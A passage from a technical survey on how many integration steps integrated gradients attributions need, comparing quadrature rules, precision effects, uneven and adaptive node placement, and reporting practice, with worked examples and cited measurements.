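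Exact integration made less difference to the explanations. Feng and colleagues ran two tests. In one, they scrambled the features of the highest-ranked nodes and measured how far the predicted probability fell. In the other, they kept only those nodes intact and measured how much of the prediction remained. APEX did better than the other methods on both tests, but ordinary numerical integrated gradients scored almost the same when applied to the same PolyGIN models. The numerical version used 50 points in these tests, so on this evidence the benefit of APEX over a well-resolved sum is that it reaches the same attributions with eight gradients.

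## How many steps are needed

The number of steps needed to approximate the integral with a finite sum depends on the model, the input, the baseline, the quadrature rule, the tolerance and the output being explained.

In logistic regression, the number of steps needed depends on whether the logit or the probability is being attributed. The logit is linear in the features, so a single gradient gives its exact attributions. Suppose the logit is −10 at the baseline and 10 at the input. The probability then stays near 0 for the first third of the path, climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 within about a fifth of it, and levels off near 1. With five midpoint steps, the attributions for the probability are 14% too large, and with ten they are 0.2% too small. If the logit at the baseline is −90 instead, the same climb takes up a fifth as much of the path, and 50 steps are needed to match the earlier accuracy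 with ten.

### Where "20 to 300" comes from

The usual advice comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, who wrote in 2017 that 20 to 300 steps approximate the integral "within 5%" in practice. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network because, they wrote, it was "highly nonlinear". Both ranges come from experience, as the paper reports no measurements of error against step count. None of its networks was a transformer.

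Later authors often treated the ranges as firmer than that. Hesse and colleagues took 300 steps as the upper bound for convergence and used 300-step attributions as the reference for their AlexNet. They compared attributions computed with 1 to 256 steps against this reference and judged 128 steps to be enough. But comparing against a reference with only slightly more steps underestimates the error. If the error falls as $1/m$, the difference from the 300-step result is 57% of the error at 128 steps and only 15% of the error at 256.

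*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) gives 20 to 1,000 steps as a reference range for transformers. This looks like the two 2017 ranges combined.

The number of steps used in practice varies widely. *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients* (Makino, Asazuma and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier work on text classification that used from 10 to 1,000 steps, always fixed for a whole model or dataset. One entry used 1,000 steps for linear and logistic regression, although a single gradient gives the exact result for a linear model.

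### Measured counts for language models

Makino and colleagues tested the 2017 ranges on the language models BERT and RoBERTa, using 100 random texts from each of three classification datasets. The baseline was an input for which the model's class probabilities were as even as possible. For the large BERT model on news articles, the attributions summed to within 5% of the correct total by 100 steps for about 60 of the 100 texts, and by 1,000 steps for 98 of them.

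These figures understate the number of steps needed, because they record the first step count at which a text came within 5%, and the gap sometimes grew again as steps were added. Even with 5,000 steps, some texts had relative gaps above 700%. Makino and colleagues attribute this to a gradient that is close to zero along most of the path and very large in a few narrow places. A coarse sum can miss such a spike, or sample it and give it far too much weight. For one text, the gap was largest at 270 steps and smallest at 870.

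The $V/m$ bound for equal steps shows how extreme the worst cases are. Integration error can produce a gap of 700% at 5,000 steps only if the summed integrand rises and falls by a total of at least 35,000 times the change in output. The output may have barely changed for those texts, or the gaps may have had one of the causes that more steps don't fix, but the relative gaps alone don't show which.

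Gauss-Legendre did consistently worse than the plain Riemann sum in these tests. BERT's integrand has no true jumps because its activation function is smooth, but a narrow enough spike evidently causes similar errors at these step counts.

There is less evidence for larger models. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, computed attributions for the answers of four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the embedding of the end-of-sequence token as the baseline. They tried nine step counts from 100 to 1,500 on 100 examples from each of three reasoning datasets. For Falcon, Llama and Mistral, the gap hardly changed beyond 500 steps, so they used 500. They used 1,000 for Qwen, whose gap varied more and fell more slowly. They suspect that Qwen's gap behaved differently because of differences in architecture.

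Their criterion was that the curve had flattened. At that point, more steps reduce the gap very little, but the gap may still be too large. An average over examples also gives little information about the worst ones.

Achara and colleagues instead set numerical limits on the gap. For an uncertainty score between 0 and 1, they required an absolute gap of at most 0.01 on average and 0.05 for any single path. They explained one prompt's score using 128 reference prompts as baselines, each with its own path. With 512 nodes on 123 of the paths and 2,048 on the five harder ones, the gap averaged 0.004 and never exceeded 0.025. This took 73,216 gradients, 28% of what 2,048 nodes on every path would have required. So even for the same model, input and output, one baseline can need four times as many steps as another.

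Aghababaei and colleagues found a similar pattern across baselines with a RoBERTa-based model that scores how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. They used 50 to 1,000 steps and filled the baseline with zeros, mask tokens, padding tokens or the average embedding. The relative gap was smallest with mask tokens, slightly larger with zeros, and largest with padding tokens and the average embedding. It levelled off at around 300 steps, most clearly for the zero and mask baselines. Some of the difference between baselines may come from the denominator, the change in output, which also varies with the baseline.

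Achara and colleagues used expected gradients, which draws its nodes at random, on four synthetic prompts. The median absolute gap was 0.014 with a closely matched prompt as the baseline, 0.065 with training prompts and 0.64 with zero embeddings. Normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size, is a likely reason for the large gap with zero embeddings. As a vector grows from zero, its rescaled version reaches nearly full size almost at once, so much of the change in output can fall within a short stretch near the baseline.

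### Numerical precision

More steps don't help if rounding has spoiled the gradient at every node. In *More Bits Won't Fix It*, Lee (2026) compared gradients of Google's language model Gemma-4 in bfloat16 and in 32-bit precision, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. On prompts of roughly 2,000 tokens or more, the similarity was at least 0.96 in the upper third of the network but close to zero in the lower third. On prompts of 200 to 350 tokens, the median in the lowest layers was about 0.7. Rounding affected Qwen3.8-27B much less, with similarities between 0.67 and 0.93 on long prompts with medical images.

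Lee was studying fine-tuning and did not compute integrated gradients. Most of the comparisons were of gradients for trainable weights, but the gradients with respect to the network's internal states also diverged, with a median similarity of 0.2 at layer 17 of 48 on prompts with images. The gradient for the input embeddings passes back through the same layers, so attributions for long prompts could easily have the same problem.

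The errors came from rounding in the forward pass, and a 32-bit backward pass after a bfloat16 forward pass reproduced the bad gradient. Checking for this problem therefore requires running both passes in 32-bit precision. For a first test, it is enough to compute attributions for a few inputs in both bfloat16 and 32-bit precision, using the same nodes, and compare them individually.

On image prompts, adding random noise of one part in 10,000 to each layer's output changed even the 32-bit gradient enough that its similarity to the undisturbed gradient fell below 0.9 in seven of ten measurements. A gradient this sensitive probably also changes quickly along the path. If so, these prompts need many steps at any precision.

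The range of a number format can also matter. Achara and colleagues found that one calculation on Llama-2-7B gave infinite or undefined values in the 16-bit format FP16 but ordinary values in bfloat16, which can represent much larger numbers. They ran their refined integrals in 32-bit precision.

### Choosing a tolerance

The 5% in the 2017 advice is a rule of thumb, and the right tolerance depends on how the attributions will be used. Suppose a conclusion depends on one word having a higher attribution (0.12) than another (0.10). The order is safe only if both per-feature errors are below 0.01, however small the completeness gap is. A rough ranking needs less accuracy. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), which uses attributions to detect maliciously altered texts, the quality of the word ranking stopped improving at 25 steps.

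An absolute limit on the gap can mislead as much as a relative one. In one of Achara and colleagues' synthetic cases, the output changed by only 0.00264 between baseline and input, so an error almost four times as large as the whole change would have passed a limit of 0.01. The actual gap was 0.000011, or 0.4% of the change. Here again, it is better to measure the gap against the sum of the absolute attributions.

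### Doubling until the result settles

Once there is a tolerance, a first run gives an estimate of the steps required. Suppose the relative gap is 8% at 50 steps and the tolerance is 1%, so the error has to shrink by a factor of 8. If it falls as $1/m$, this takes

$$50 \times 8 = 400$$

steps. If it falls as $1/m^2$, it takes

$$50 \times \sqrt{8} \approx 141.$$

Doubling the number of steps once helps tell the two cases apart, because at 100 steps the gap would be 4% in the first and 2% in the second. Kinks and spikes make the ratio between the gaps before and after doubling erratic, so the estimate is good for planning but can't replace the check.

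Makino and colleagues recommend raising the count in powers of two, separately for each input, until the error settles. They look only at the gap, which misses errors that cancel between features. A fuller procedure also compares the attributions:

1. Fix the output, baseline, path, rule and numerical precision.
2. Compute the attributions and the gap at a modest count, such as 50.
3. Double $m$. Record the new gap and the distance between the old and new attribution vectors, divided by the length of the new one.
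4. Stop when both numbers are within tolerance after two doublings in a row, since a single good result may be luck.
5. Set a maximum count. If an input reaches it without settling, look for another cause and report the failure.

For the comparison in step 3, Achara and colleagues require a relative distance of at most 0.10, a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, a rank correlation of at least 0.95, and 80% overlap among the three highest-ranked tokens. They describe these thresholds as choices for their own study. A relative distance of 0.10 seems generous for interpreting individual values.

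When the number of steps doubles, the right-endpoint rule can reuse the gradients at its old nodes, but the midpoint and Gauss-Legendre rules can't. Starting at 50 steps and doubling until 400 therefore takes 400 gradients in total with the right-endpoint rule and 50 + 100 + 200 + 400 = 750 with either of the others.

The path must stay the same as the number of steps grows. In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) use a path through the embeddings of real words, and choosing more words would change that path. They reduce the error by inserting extra points between the words already chosen.

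A project that needs one step count for a whole dataset can choose it from a pilot sample, as long as the choice is based on the inputs that converge most slowly. Averages, like those for CIFAR10, hide these inputs. Lucatelli and colleagues tested their weather and ocean tool on 50 random targets and on the 50 with the largest prediction errors, and measured the correlation between attributions with $m$ and $2m$ steps. At $m = 4$ the gap still varied considerably, and they suggest 8 steps for users with a local GPU. Including badly predicted targets is sensible, but they aren't necessarily hard to integrate, so the sample should also include the inputs with the largest gaps.

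Choosing the number of steps separately for each input can save a lot of computation. In the BERT example, using 1,000 steps for each of the 98 texts that came within 5% would take 98,000 gradient evaluations. Stopping at the first step count that brought each text within 5% would take at most 60 × 100 + 38 × 1,000 = 44,000, though a safer stopping rule would save less.

### What the steps cost

The backward pass at each node needs gradients only for the input, not the weights, so it takes about as much computation as the forward pass. An explanation with 500 steps therefore takes about as much computation as 1,000 ordinary predictions.

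For a language model with 8 billion parameters, a forward pass takes roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token. For a 200-token prompt and 500 integration nodes, the total is about $3.2 \times 10^{15}$ operations, which take about half a minute on a GPU that sustains $10^{14}$ per second. A thousand such prompts take about nine hours. Wang and Atanasova also compute separate attributions for every token of the model's answer, which multiplies the computation by the answer's length. Sarpong and Commey consider the method too computationally demanding to be practical for models with a trillion parameters.

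The nodes don't depend on one another, so a GPU can process many of them in one batch. This makes integrated gradients fast on small models. On short tweets, Aghababaei and colleagues measured 0.45 seconds per text for integrated gradients with 300 steps and 0.046 seconds for DeepLIFT, a related method that needs only about one backward pass. Integrated gradients took only about 10 times as long despite using about 300 times as many backward passes, probably because a single short text leaves most of the GPU idle.

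For larger models, memory limits the batch size. The backward pass needs the intermediate values of the forward pass, so memory use grows with the number of nodes in a batch and the length of the text. On GPUs with no more than 24 gigabytes, Achara and colleagues processed eight nodes at a time for a 3-billion-parameter model and two at a time for a 7-billion-parameter model. Splitting the nodes into smaller batches leaves the sum unchanged apart from rounding, so memory limits the speed but not $m$. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit precision roughly doubles the memory for each node.

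Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on the use. Wang and Atanasova gave each model a list of the most important input words so that it could improve its written explanation. They then measured how often the explanation failed to mention a word that had changed the answer. The failure rate was 36.3% with words from integrated gradients and 36.0% with words from attention weights, which need no integration steps.

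### What to report

Four of the ten items in the reporting checklist that Sarpong and Commey published in July 2026 bear on integration error. Authors should state the output they explain (including whether it is a logit or a probability), the baseline, the path and its number of steps, and the approximation error. The survey gives the example of an image classifier, with the logit of the predicted class as the output, a blurred image as the baseline, 200 steps, and an error below 1% relative to 2,000 steps. The 2,000-step reference is fine enough because, if the error falls as $1/m$, the difference between the two results is 90% of the error at 200 steps.

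A step count is hard to interpret without the quadrature rule, which the checklist doesn't explicitly include. Aghababaei and colleagues give a formula with $N + 1$ terms, each with weight $1/N$, but ran their experiments in Captum, which defaults to Gauss-Legendre. A reader repeating their 300-step calculation has to guess which rule they used. Numerical precision belongs in the report for the same reason.

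A single error figure is also not enough when a few inputs have much larger errors than the rest. A paper can report the median, 95th percentile and maximum gap in one sentence, along with the number of inputs that never met the tolerance. Many papers report none of these. *LIG*, for example, divides each contribution by the exact change in output, so the contributions should add up to 1. The difference between their sum and 1 is the relative gap, which the paper could have reported without extra computation.

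## Placing the steps where the gradient changes

The step counts so far are for nodes placed in the same pattern on every path. But a model's output and gradients change much faster on some stretches of a path than on others. Moving nodes to the stretches with faster change can reduce the error without extra gradient evaluations.

### Where the output and the gradient change

Bhat and Raychowdhury ran the classifier InceptionV3 on images along the path from a black image to one photograph. The probability of the correct class reached 0.83 at α = 0.25 and ended at 0.89. Even spacing puts three quarters of the nodes after α = 0.25, where the probability rises by only 0.06.

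Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured the same flattening in logits, averaged over 2,500 ImageNet photographs. They used an input of zeros as the baseline, which is a grey image for these models. They recorded where along the path the logit first reached 90% and 99% of its total change. They also split each path at the 90% point and compared the summed absolute attributions from the two parts.

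| Model | α at 90% of the change | α at 99% of the change | Absolute attributions, later part ÷ earlier part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.280 | 0.493 | 2.54 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.382 | 0.606 | 1.82 |
| VGG-19 | 0.489 | 0.759 | 1.82 |

The last column is surprising because, on Inception-v3, the later part of the path accounts for a tenth of the change in output, yet its attributions are on average two and a half times as large as those from the earlier part. These large positive and negative attributions nearly cancel when summed. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) shows the same effect for a single photograph with a black baseline. From α = 0.3 onward, the output's slope along the path is close to zero, but the gradient stays large.

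So individual attributions can change a lot even where the output is flat. The integration error depends on how much the gradient changes between nodes, so one node is enough for a stretch where the gradient is large but constant.

Swain and Singhi estimated this change feature by feature for InceptionV3 and found that it peaks at about α = 0.1. They suggest that the network learned to recognise dark images because it was trained on images with randomly altered brightness, so its gradients change rapidly once the image is slightly bright. Sundararajan and colleagues found that Inception's internal activations also level off. In the deepest layer they measured, the cosine distance to the full image's activations was below 0.01 beyond α = 0.6. These findings give good reason to place more nodes near the baseline in these image models, which the flat output alone would not have done.

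### The square-root rule

Suppose the path consists of several intervals and interval $j$ gets $m_j$ equal steps. For the left and right rules, the error in that interval is at most $c_j/m_j$, where $c_j$ is the interval's length times the total variation of the integrand inside it. The task is to minimise

$$\sum_j \frac{c_j}{m_j} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_j m_j = m.$$

One more step in interval $j$ lowers its error bound by about $c_j/m_j^2$. If this saving were larger in one interval than in another, moving a step there would reduce the total. At the best division the savings are therefore equal, which means that $m_j$ is proportional to $\sqrt{c_j}$:

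$$m_j = m\,\frac{\sqrt{c_j}}{\sum_k \sqrt{c_k}}, \qquad \text{with total error at most} \qquad \frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_j \sqrt{c_j}\Big)^2.$$

For example, let $c_j$ be 25 in the first of four intervals and 1 in each of the others, with 56 steps to divide.

| Division | Steps per interval | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 14, 14, 14, 14 | 2.00 |
| In proportion to $c_j$ | 50, 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 |
| In proportion to $\sqrt{c_j}$ | 35, 7, 7, 7 | 1.14 |

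Dividing the steps in direct proportion to $c_j$ gives no improvement over even spacing. With $n$ intervals, both divisions give a bound of $n\sum_j c_j/m$, whatever the values of $c_j$. The proportional division takes so many steps from the quiet intervals that their errors grow by as much as the busy interval's error shrinks.

The square root applies when the error falls as $1/m_j$. For the midpoint or trapezoid rule on a smooth integrand, the error falls as $1/m_j^2$, and the same argument gives a cube root, which spreads the steps more evenly.

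Unevenly spaced nodes also need unequal weights, since each gradient must count in proportion to the length of its step. Averaging the gradients equally would overweight the stretches where nodes are denser. The result would be a path-weighted variant of integrated gradients, like the one Kamalov and colleagues compute on purpose, and adding nodes would not bring it closer to the ordinary attributions.

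### Probing the output first

Bhat and Raychowdhury turn the square-root rule into a procedure with two stages:

1. Cut the path into $n$ equal intervals and run the model at the $n + 1$ boundaries. This takes only forward passes.
2. Give each interval steps in proportion to the square root of the absolute change in class probability across it, and space the steps evenly within the interval.

If their example photograph is divided into four intervals, and the probability starts near 0 and rises by 0.02 in each of the last three, the first interval gets about 68% of the steps and each of the others about 11%. Allocating steps in direct proportion to the change in probability would give 93% and 2%. Bhat and Raychowdhury tried this and rejected it because it left almost no steps for the flat intervals, which is the problem shown in the table above.

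The change in output is a proxy for $c_j$. If the output rises at a constant rate across an interval, the summed integrand is constant, and the interval gets many steps when one would be enough. If the output rises and falls back to the same value between two boundaries, the measured change is zero and the interval gets no steps, although the integrand varies a lot. The integrands for individual features can also vary while the output hardly changes.

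With InceptionV3 on ImageNet photographs, the procedure reached an absolute completeness gap of 0.02 with 2.7 times fewer steps than even spacing, and a gap of 0.005 with 3.6 times fewer. GPU running time fell by factors of 2.6 and 3.6. The extra forward passes took 0.2% to 3.2% of that time.

Adding intervals reduced the gap only up to eight. Beyond that, some intervals received so few steps that the gap grew again. Setting a minimum number of steps per interval would be an obvious remedy. The paper's printed formula, whose weights add up to slightly more than 1, may also have contributed. In an interval with a single step, it gives both ends full weight and so counts the interval twice. In a flat interval this barely changes the total, but it doubles the interval's contribution to each feature's attribution.

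These savings are for probabilities and may be smaller for logits. Miglani and colleagues point out that softmax multiplies the gradient of the target logit by $p(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the class probability. This factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.10 at $p = 0.89$, so probability gradients tend to shrink once the model is confident. This probably explains why Bhat and Raychowdhury found the largest gradients where the probability climbs, while Miglani and colleagues found large logit gradients on the flat stretch too.

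### One set of nodes for a whole model

Swain and Singhi's method, RiemannOpt, works from the gradients themselves. For uneven nodes $\alpha_0 < \alpha_1 < \ldots$ and the left rule, the error in one feature's integral is approximately at most

$$\frac12 \sum_k |g'(\alpha_k)|\,(\alpha_{k+1} - \alpha_k)^2,$$

where $g'$ is the slope of that feature's integrand. RiemannOpt estimates the slopes from the differences between gradients at 128 evenly spaced nodes, takes their absolute values, and averages them over all features and 200 correctly classified images. A numerical optimiser then looks for the nodes that minimise the bound. With many nodes, the best spacing makes their density proportional to $\sqrt{|g'|}$, which is the square-root rule again.

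RiemannOpt takes absolute values before averaging, so changes in different features can't cancel. Its nodes are therefore chosen to reduce the per-feature errors, whereas Bhat and Raychowdhury's procedure uses only the output.

RiemannOpt uses the same nodes for every image. Finding them takes 200 × 128 = 25,600 gradients, plus the optimisation. That is 4% of the 640,000 gradients needed to explain 40,000 images with 16 nodes each. With only ten images to explain, the same gradients would be enough for 2,560 nodes per image, so there would be no point in using RiemannOpt.

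The next table shows the average relative gaps that Swain and Singhi measured on ImageNet photographs, now with RiemannOpt included. They tested ordinary integrated gradients, guided integrated gradients (Guided IG), and Blur IG, whose path starts from a heavily blurred image and sharpens it.

| Method | 16 samples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.708 | 0.374 | 0.166 | 0.066 |
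| With RiemannOpt | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.123 | 0.065 |
| Blur IG | 0.886 | 0.554 | 0.268 | 0.114 |
| With RiemannOpt | 0.269 | 0.123 | 0.058 | 0.041 |
| Guided IG | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.725 | 0.612 |
| With RiemannOpt | 0.666 | 0.731 | 0.711 | 0.610 |

The benefit is largest for Blur IG, which does as well with 16 optimised nodes as with 64 evenly spaced ones. The image on its path becomes recognisable only near the end, at about α = 0.8, so even spacing wastes most of the nodes when there are few of them. For ordinary integrated gradients, optimising the nodes reduces the gap by 43% with 16 nodes, 26% with 64 and less than 2% with 128.

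The benefit may disappear because RiemannOpt measures the slopes on a grid of 128 points, which is too coarse to guide the placement of 128 nodes. Uneven spacing may also destroy a helpful cancellation. The left rule underestimates the integral where the integrand rises and overestimates it where the integrand falls. With equal steps, these errors largely cancel if the integrand starts and ends at similar values, but with unequal steps they generally don't.

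For example, a summed integrand might rise linearly from 0 at the baseline to 2 at α = 0.2, then fall linearly to 0 at the input. Its exact integral is 1. Its slopes are 10 and −2.5, so the square-root rule puts 4 of 12 steps before the peak and 8 after it.

| Nodes and weights, 12 steps | Bound on the error | Computed total |
|---|---|---|
| Even, left rule | 0.167 | 0.990 |
| Square-root spacing, left rule | 0.150 | 1.050 |
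| Square-root spacing, trapezoid rule | | 1 |

The square-root spacing improves the bound but makes the actual error five times as large. Swain and Singhi's figures fit this pattern. From 16 to 128 samples, the completeness gap of ordinary integrated gradients shrinks by a factor of 10.7 with evenly spaced nodes but only 6.2 with optimised ones. An error proportional to $1/m$ would shrink by a factor of 8.

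The trapezoid rule removes most of this problem but needs one more gradient. It weights each inner node by half the combined length of the two neighbouring steps. It is exact in the example because a node happens to lie on the peak. *Provably Accurate Adaptive Sampling for Collocation Points in Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2025), a paper on choosing training points for networks that solve differential equations, contains a trapezoid example with 25 points. Concentrating the points where the function is steep cut the relative error from 0.59% to 0.049%.

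Sharing nodes between images assumes that gradients change at similar places on all paths. Swain and Singhi plotted the slopes for several individual images and judged the curves roughly alike. This similarity is plausible for photographs whose paths all start from the same dark baseline, but it needs checking again for another model, baseline or path. The assumption is riskier for language models, where different baselines for the same prompt can require very different step counts.

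Kapishnikov and colleagues explain that at each step, Guided IG finds the pixels with the smallest gradients, typically a tenth of them, and moves only those toward their final values. RiemannOpt's bound assumes a fixed integrand, which Guided IG therefore doesn't have, and even with 128 samples RiemannOpt leaves the average gap above 60%. Guided IG also needs each gradient before it can take the next step, so a GPU can't process the nodes for one image in parallel.

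### Samples in proportion to logit growth

*Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) introduces an attribution method that uses uneven sampling. The method multiplies the gradient at each path position by $\varphi'(\alpha)$, the slope of the output there, so stretches where the output is flat contribute almost nothing. With this weighting, the attributions generally do not add up to the change in output. A few steep stretches dominate the integral, so the method needs many samples there. In one of the paper's examples, the logit rises from 0 to 7.2 in the first fifth of the path, and the algorithm places 31 of its 50 samples there.

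The algorithm first evaluates the logit at the boundaries of $N$ equal intervals. With a budget of $M$ samples, interval $j$ then gets

$$m_j = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{\Delta F_j}{F(x) - F(x')}\,M\right),$$

where $\Delta F_j$ is the rise of the logit across the interval. This is direct proportion, not a square root, and the formula keeps the sign of the change. If the logit falls, $m_j$ can be negative.

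Suppose the logit is 0, 6, 9, 8 and 10 at the boundaries of four intervals, and the budget is 50 samples. The formula assigns the intervals 30, 15, −5 and 10 samples. The positive counts add up to 55, which exceeds the budget. A loop over −5 samples does not run, so the third interval drops out. If ordinary integrated gradients used samples allocated this way, the total would approach 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 instead of 10 as the budget grew. If the output changes little overall, the small denominator can produce very large positive and negative counts.

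Rounding removes more of the path. With 50 samples, any interval that accounts for less than 1% of the logit's change gets no samples. In Miglani and colleagues' averages for Inception-v3, the last 72% of the path accounts for 10% of the change. With 50 intervals, that part of the path would contain 36 of them. If they shared the 10% evenly, each would account for less than 0.3% of the change, and the printed formula would skip them all.

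This does limited harm to integrated decision gradients because the factor $\varphi'$ nearly removes flat stretches. For ordinary integrated gradients, it cuts out a part of the integral that often holds most of the absolute attributions. An implementation would avoid all of these problems by taking the square root of the absolute change, giving every interval at least a couple of steps, and then rescaling the counts to fit the budget.

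Probing also takes more computation here than in Bhat and Raychowdhury's procedure. Walker and colleagues recommend $N = M$, based on average scores for ten images. With 50 intervals and 50 samples, the forward passes for probing add about half as much computation as the gradients require.

### Accuracy and heatmap scores

Walker and colleagues conclude that adaptive sampling makes only a "minor" difference to ordinary integrated gradients, but they measured the quality of the heatmaps instead of the completeness gap. Their conclusion therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the large savings in the other two papers.

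They used two common tests. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in order of attribution, highest first. The deletion test blacks out pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under the curve of the class probability, so a good heatmap has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. On the classifier ResNet-101, the results were:

| Method | Sampling | Insertion | Deletion |
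|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Even | 0.513 | 0.167 |
| Integrated gradients | Adaptive | 0.532 | 0.146 |
| Integrated decision gradients | Even | 0.546 | 0.135 |
| Integrated decision gradients | Adaptive | 0.586 | 0.110 |

"Minor" is a fair description of the improvement in insertion score for ordinary integrated gradients, which was 0.019 compared with 0.040 for the new method. It is less fair for deletion, where the score for ordinary integrated gradients improved by 0.021, almost as much as the 0.025 for the new method.

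These gains may not come from a more accurate integral. Walker and colleagues explain that the adaptive version includes fewer gradients from the flat part of the path. But a correct quadrature rule weights each stretch by its length, however many nodes it contains, so placing fewer nodes on the flat part would not reduce its influence. The printed algorithm does reduce that influence wherever the node count rounds to zero, because it then leaves the stretch out.

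Miglani and colleagues' Left IG deliberately stops integrating once the logit has reached 90% of its change. On Inception-v3, its attributions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.63 to those of the full integral, so it approximates integrated gradients poorly. Yet it scored better than the full integral (0.284 against 0.249, where higher is better) on a test that compares removing the highest-ranked pixels first with removing the lowest-ranked first. Heatmap scores can therefore improve even when the attributions move further from the full integral.

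Swain and Singhi also report better insertion scores, but the drop in the completeness gap is more direct evidence that their nodes reduce integration error. However, the gap measures only the error in the total attribution. Neither they nor Bhat and Raychowdhury compare the attributions of individual pixels with a well-resolved reference, which would be the best test of uneven spacing. On the available evidence, uneven spacing is worthwhile when there are few nodes or when the gradient changes quickly in one short stretch of the path, but it is of little use for ordinary integrated gradients on InceptionV3 once there are about 128 nodes.

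### Refinement during the calculation

All three algorithms fix the nodes before the main calculation. Adaptive quadrature, a standard tool of numerical analysis since the 1960s, chooses them during the calculation. It integrates over an interval, estimates the error and, if the estimate is too large, halves the interval and repeats the process on each half.

Adaptive Simpson integration estimates its error by applying Simpson's rule twice, once to the whole interval and once to its two halves. For a smooth integrand, halving the steps divides the error by about 16. If the finer result has error $e$, the coarser one has error $16e$, and they differ by $15e$. The estimated error is therefore the difference divided by 15. Each half reuses three values from the parent interval, so testing it requires only two new evaluations.

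Gauss-Kronrod integration starts with a Gauss-Legendre rule and adds nodes among the existing ones to create a more accurate rule. A 7-node rule, for example, needs 8 more. Because the two rules share nodes, the difference between their results indicates the error without extra evaluations. *orderStatMoments* (2026), which documents a statistics package, describes how R's standard integration function uses a 21-node rule that contains a 10-node Gauss rule. At each step, the function bisects the interval with the largest error estimate.

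Bisection works very well on an isolated ReLU kink. Suppose a network's output along the path is $\mathrm{ReLU}(3\alpha - 1)$, so that the summed integrand jumps from 0 to 3 at α = ⅓. Adaptive Simpson integration starts with five evaluations. Each bisection adds four more, and the half without the jump passes the error test immediately because the integrand is constant there. After ten bisections and 45 evaluations, the jump lies in an interval of length 1/1024, and the error is at most 3/1024, or about 0.003. With 45 equal steps, the guaranteed bound is 3/45, or about 0.07. The advantage shrinks when the path has thousands of kinks, as in Sotoudeh and Thakur's CIFAR10 networks, because there is no region without kinks where the routine could save evaluations.

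Integrated gradients needs one set of nodes for all features, so the routine has to combine their error estimates into a single number, such as the Euclidean length of the vector of estimates. Estimating the error only from the summed integrand would again hide errors that cancel. But the sum provides an additional check, because its exact integral over any interval from $a$ to $b$ is $\varphi(b) - \varphi(a)$. Each interval therefore has its own completeness gap, which takes only forward passes at its ends to check. This can catch a narrow spike that all the nodes missed. Both quadrature rules would give the same estimate, as if the integrand were flat, but the change in output between the two ends would differ from that estimate.

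*A Step Towards Forgetting* (Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson, 2026) applies adaptive integration to a close relative of integrated gradients to study how training a language model on a new task damages its performance on an old one. The path runs through the model's weights, from their values before a training update to their values after it. The method divides the change in the old task's loss between the current gradient and the optimiser's memory of earlier gradients. For two of the three models, 204 of 252 paths passed every check on the separate components, and for the third, all 24 did. The checks showed that adaptive refinement had left about a fifth of the paths unresolved for the first two models.

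### Why GPUs favour fixed nodes

Adaptive quadrature can't be batched as fully as quadrature with fixed nodes. A routine that bisects one interval at a time must wait for each result before choosing the next nodes, which may leave most of the GPU idle. *Towards quantitative precision in functional QCD I* (2024) reports that, in a particle physics calculation, fixed-order quadrature was at least ten times faster than adaptive routines, mainly because it was easy to run in parallel. The integrands there were very regular, so adaptivity had little benefit.

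The usual remedy is to refine many intervals at once. *PAGANI* (Sakiotis, Arumugam and colleagues, 2021) does this for integrals over several variables. It processes and subdivides all remaining regions in parallel and filters out those that need no more work. *Adaptive Multidimensional Quadrature on Multi-GPU Systems* (2025) also has to move work between GPUs, because some regions need far more refinement than others. The bookkeeping is simpler for integrated gradients, which has only one variable, the position along the path.

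A recent scheme for one-dimensional paths would fit integrated gradients well. Hegazy, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Path Optimization for Finding Transition States*, search for the path that atoms follow during a chemical reaction, and repeatedly integrate a vector of derivatives along it. Their integrator, PadaQuad, works in rounds:

1. It starts with 11 intervals and evaluates the integrand at nine points in each, in as few batches as memory allows.
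2. In every interval, it compares a 7-point Gauss-Kronrod result with the 3-point Gauss result it contains. The length of the difference vector is the error estimate.
3. It splits all the intervals that fail the tolerance and evaluates the new halves together. By default, it splits an interval at most five times.
4. It keeps the final intervals, merging those that turned out to be unnecessarily fine, as the starting point for the next integral.

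With such a starting point, PadaQuad generally needed only two or three rounds. For integrated gradients, the intervals from one image could be the starting point for the next, since Swain and Singhi found similar patterns across images. Accurate attributions would probably need more rounds, however. Hegazy and colleagues allowed the estimated error in each interval to be as large as the length of the whole integral, which was enough to guide their optimisation, but a tolerance of 1% would require more refinement. The initial 99 evaluations are also more than many image explanations use in total, so a version for integrated gradients should start with fewer intervals.

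Large language models are better candidates for an adaptive routine. They often need hundreds of nodes, and memory may limit the batch to a few at a time, as it did for Achara and colleagues. If a GPU can hold only two nodes, waiting for their results before choosing the next two adds little time. Achara and colleagues chose a node count for each path, but their final number of gradients overstates the savings because it leaves out earlier runs and checks. An adaptive routine would do much of that work as part of the integration, because the gradients it uses to estimate the error also count toward the integral.

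## Methods that make the attributions add up at any step count

Some methods remove the completeness gap at any step count, whereas well-placed nodes only shrink it. These methods measure the actual change in the output across each step and divide that change among the features.

Banks use the same method to explain why two forecasts differ. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe an analyst who starts from the old inputs and switches them to new values one at a time. The analyst reruns the forecast after each switch and credits the change in the forecast to the input just switched. The credits always add up to the whole difference, but they generally depend on the order of switching.

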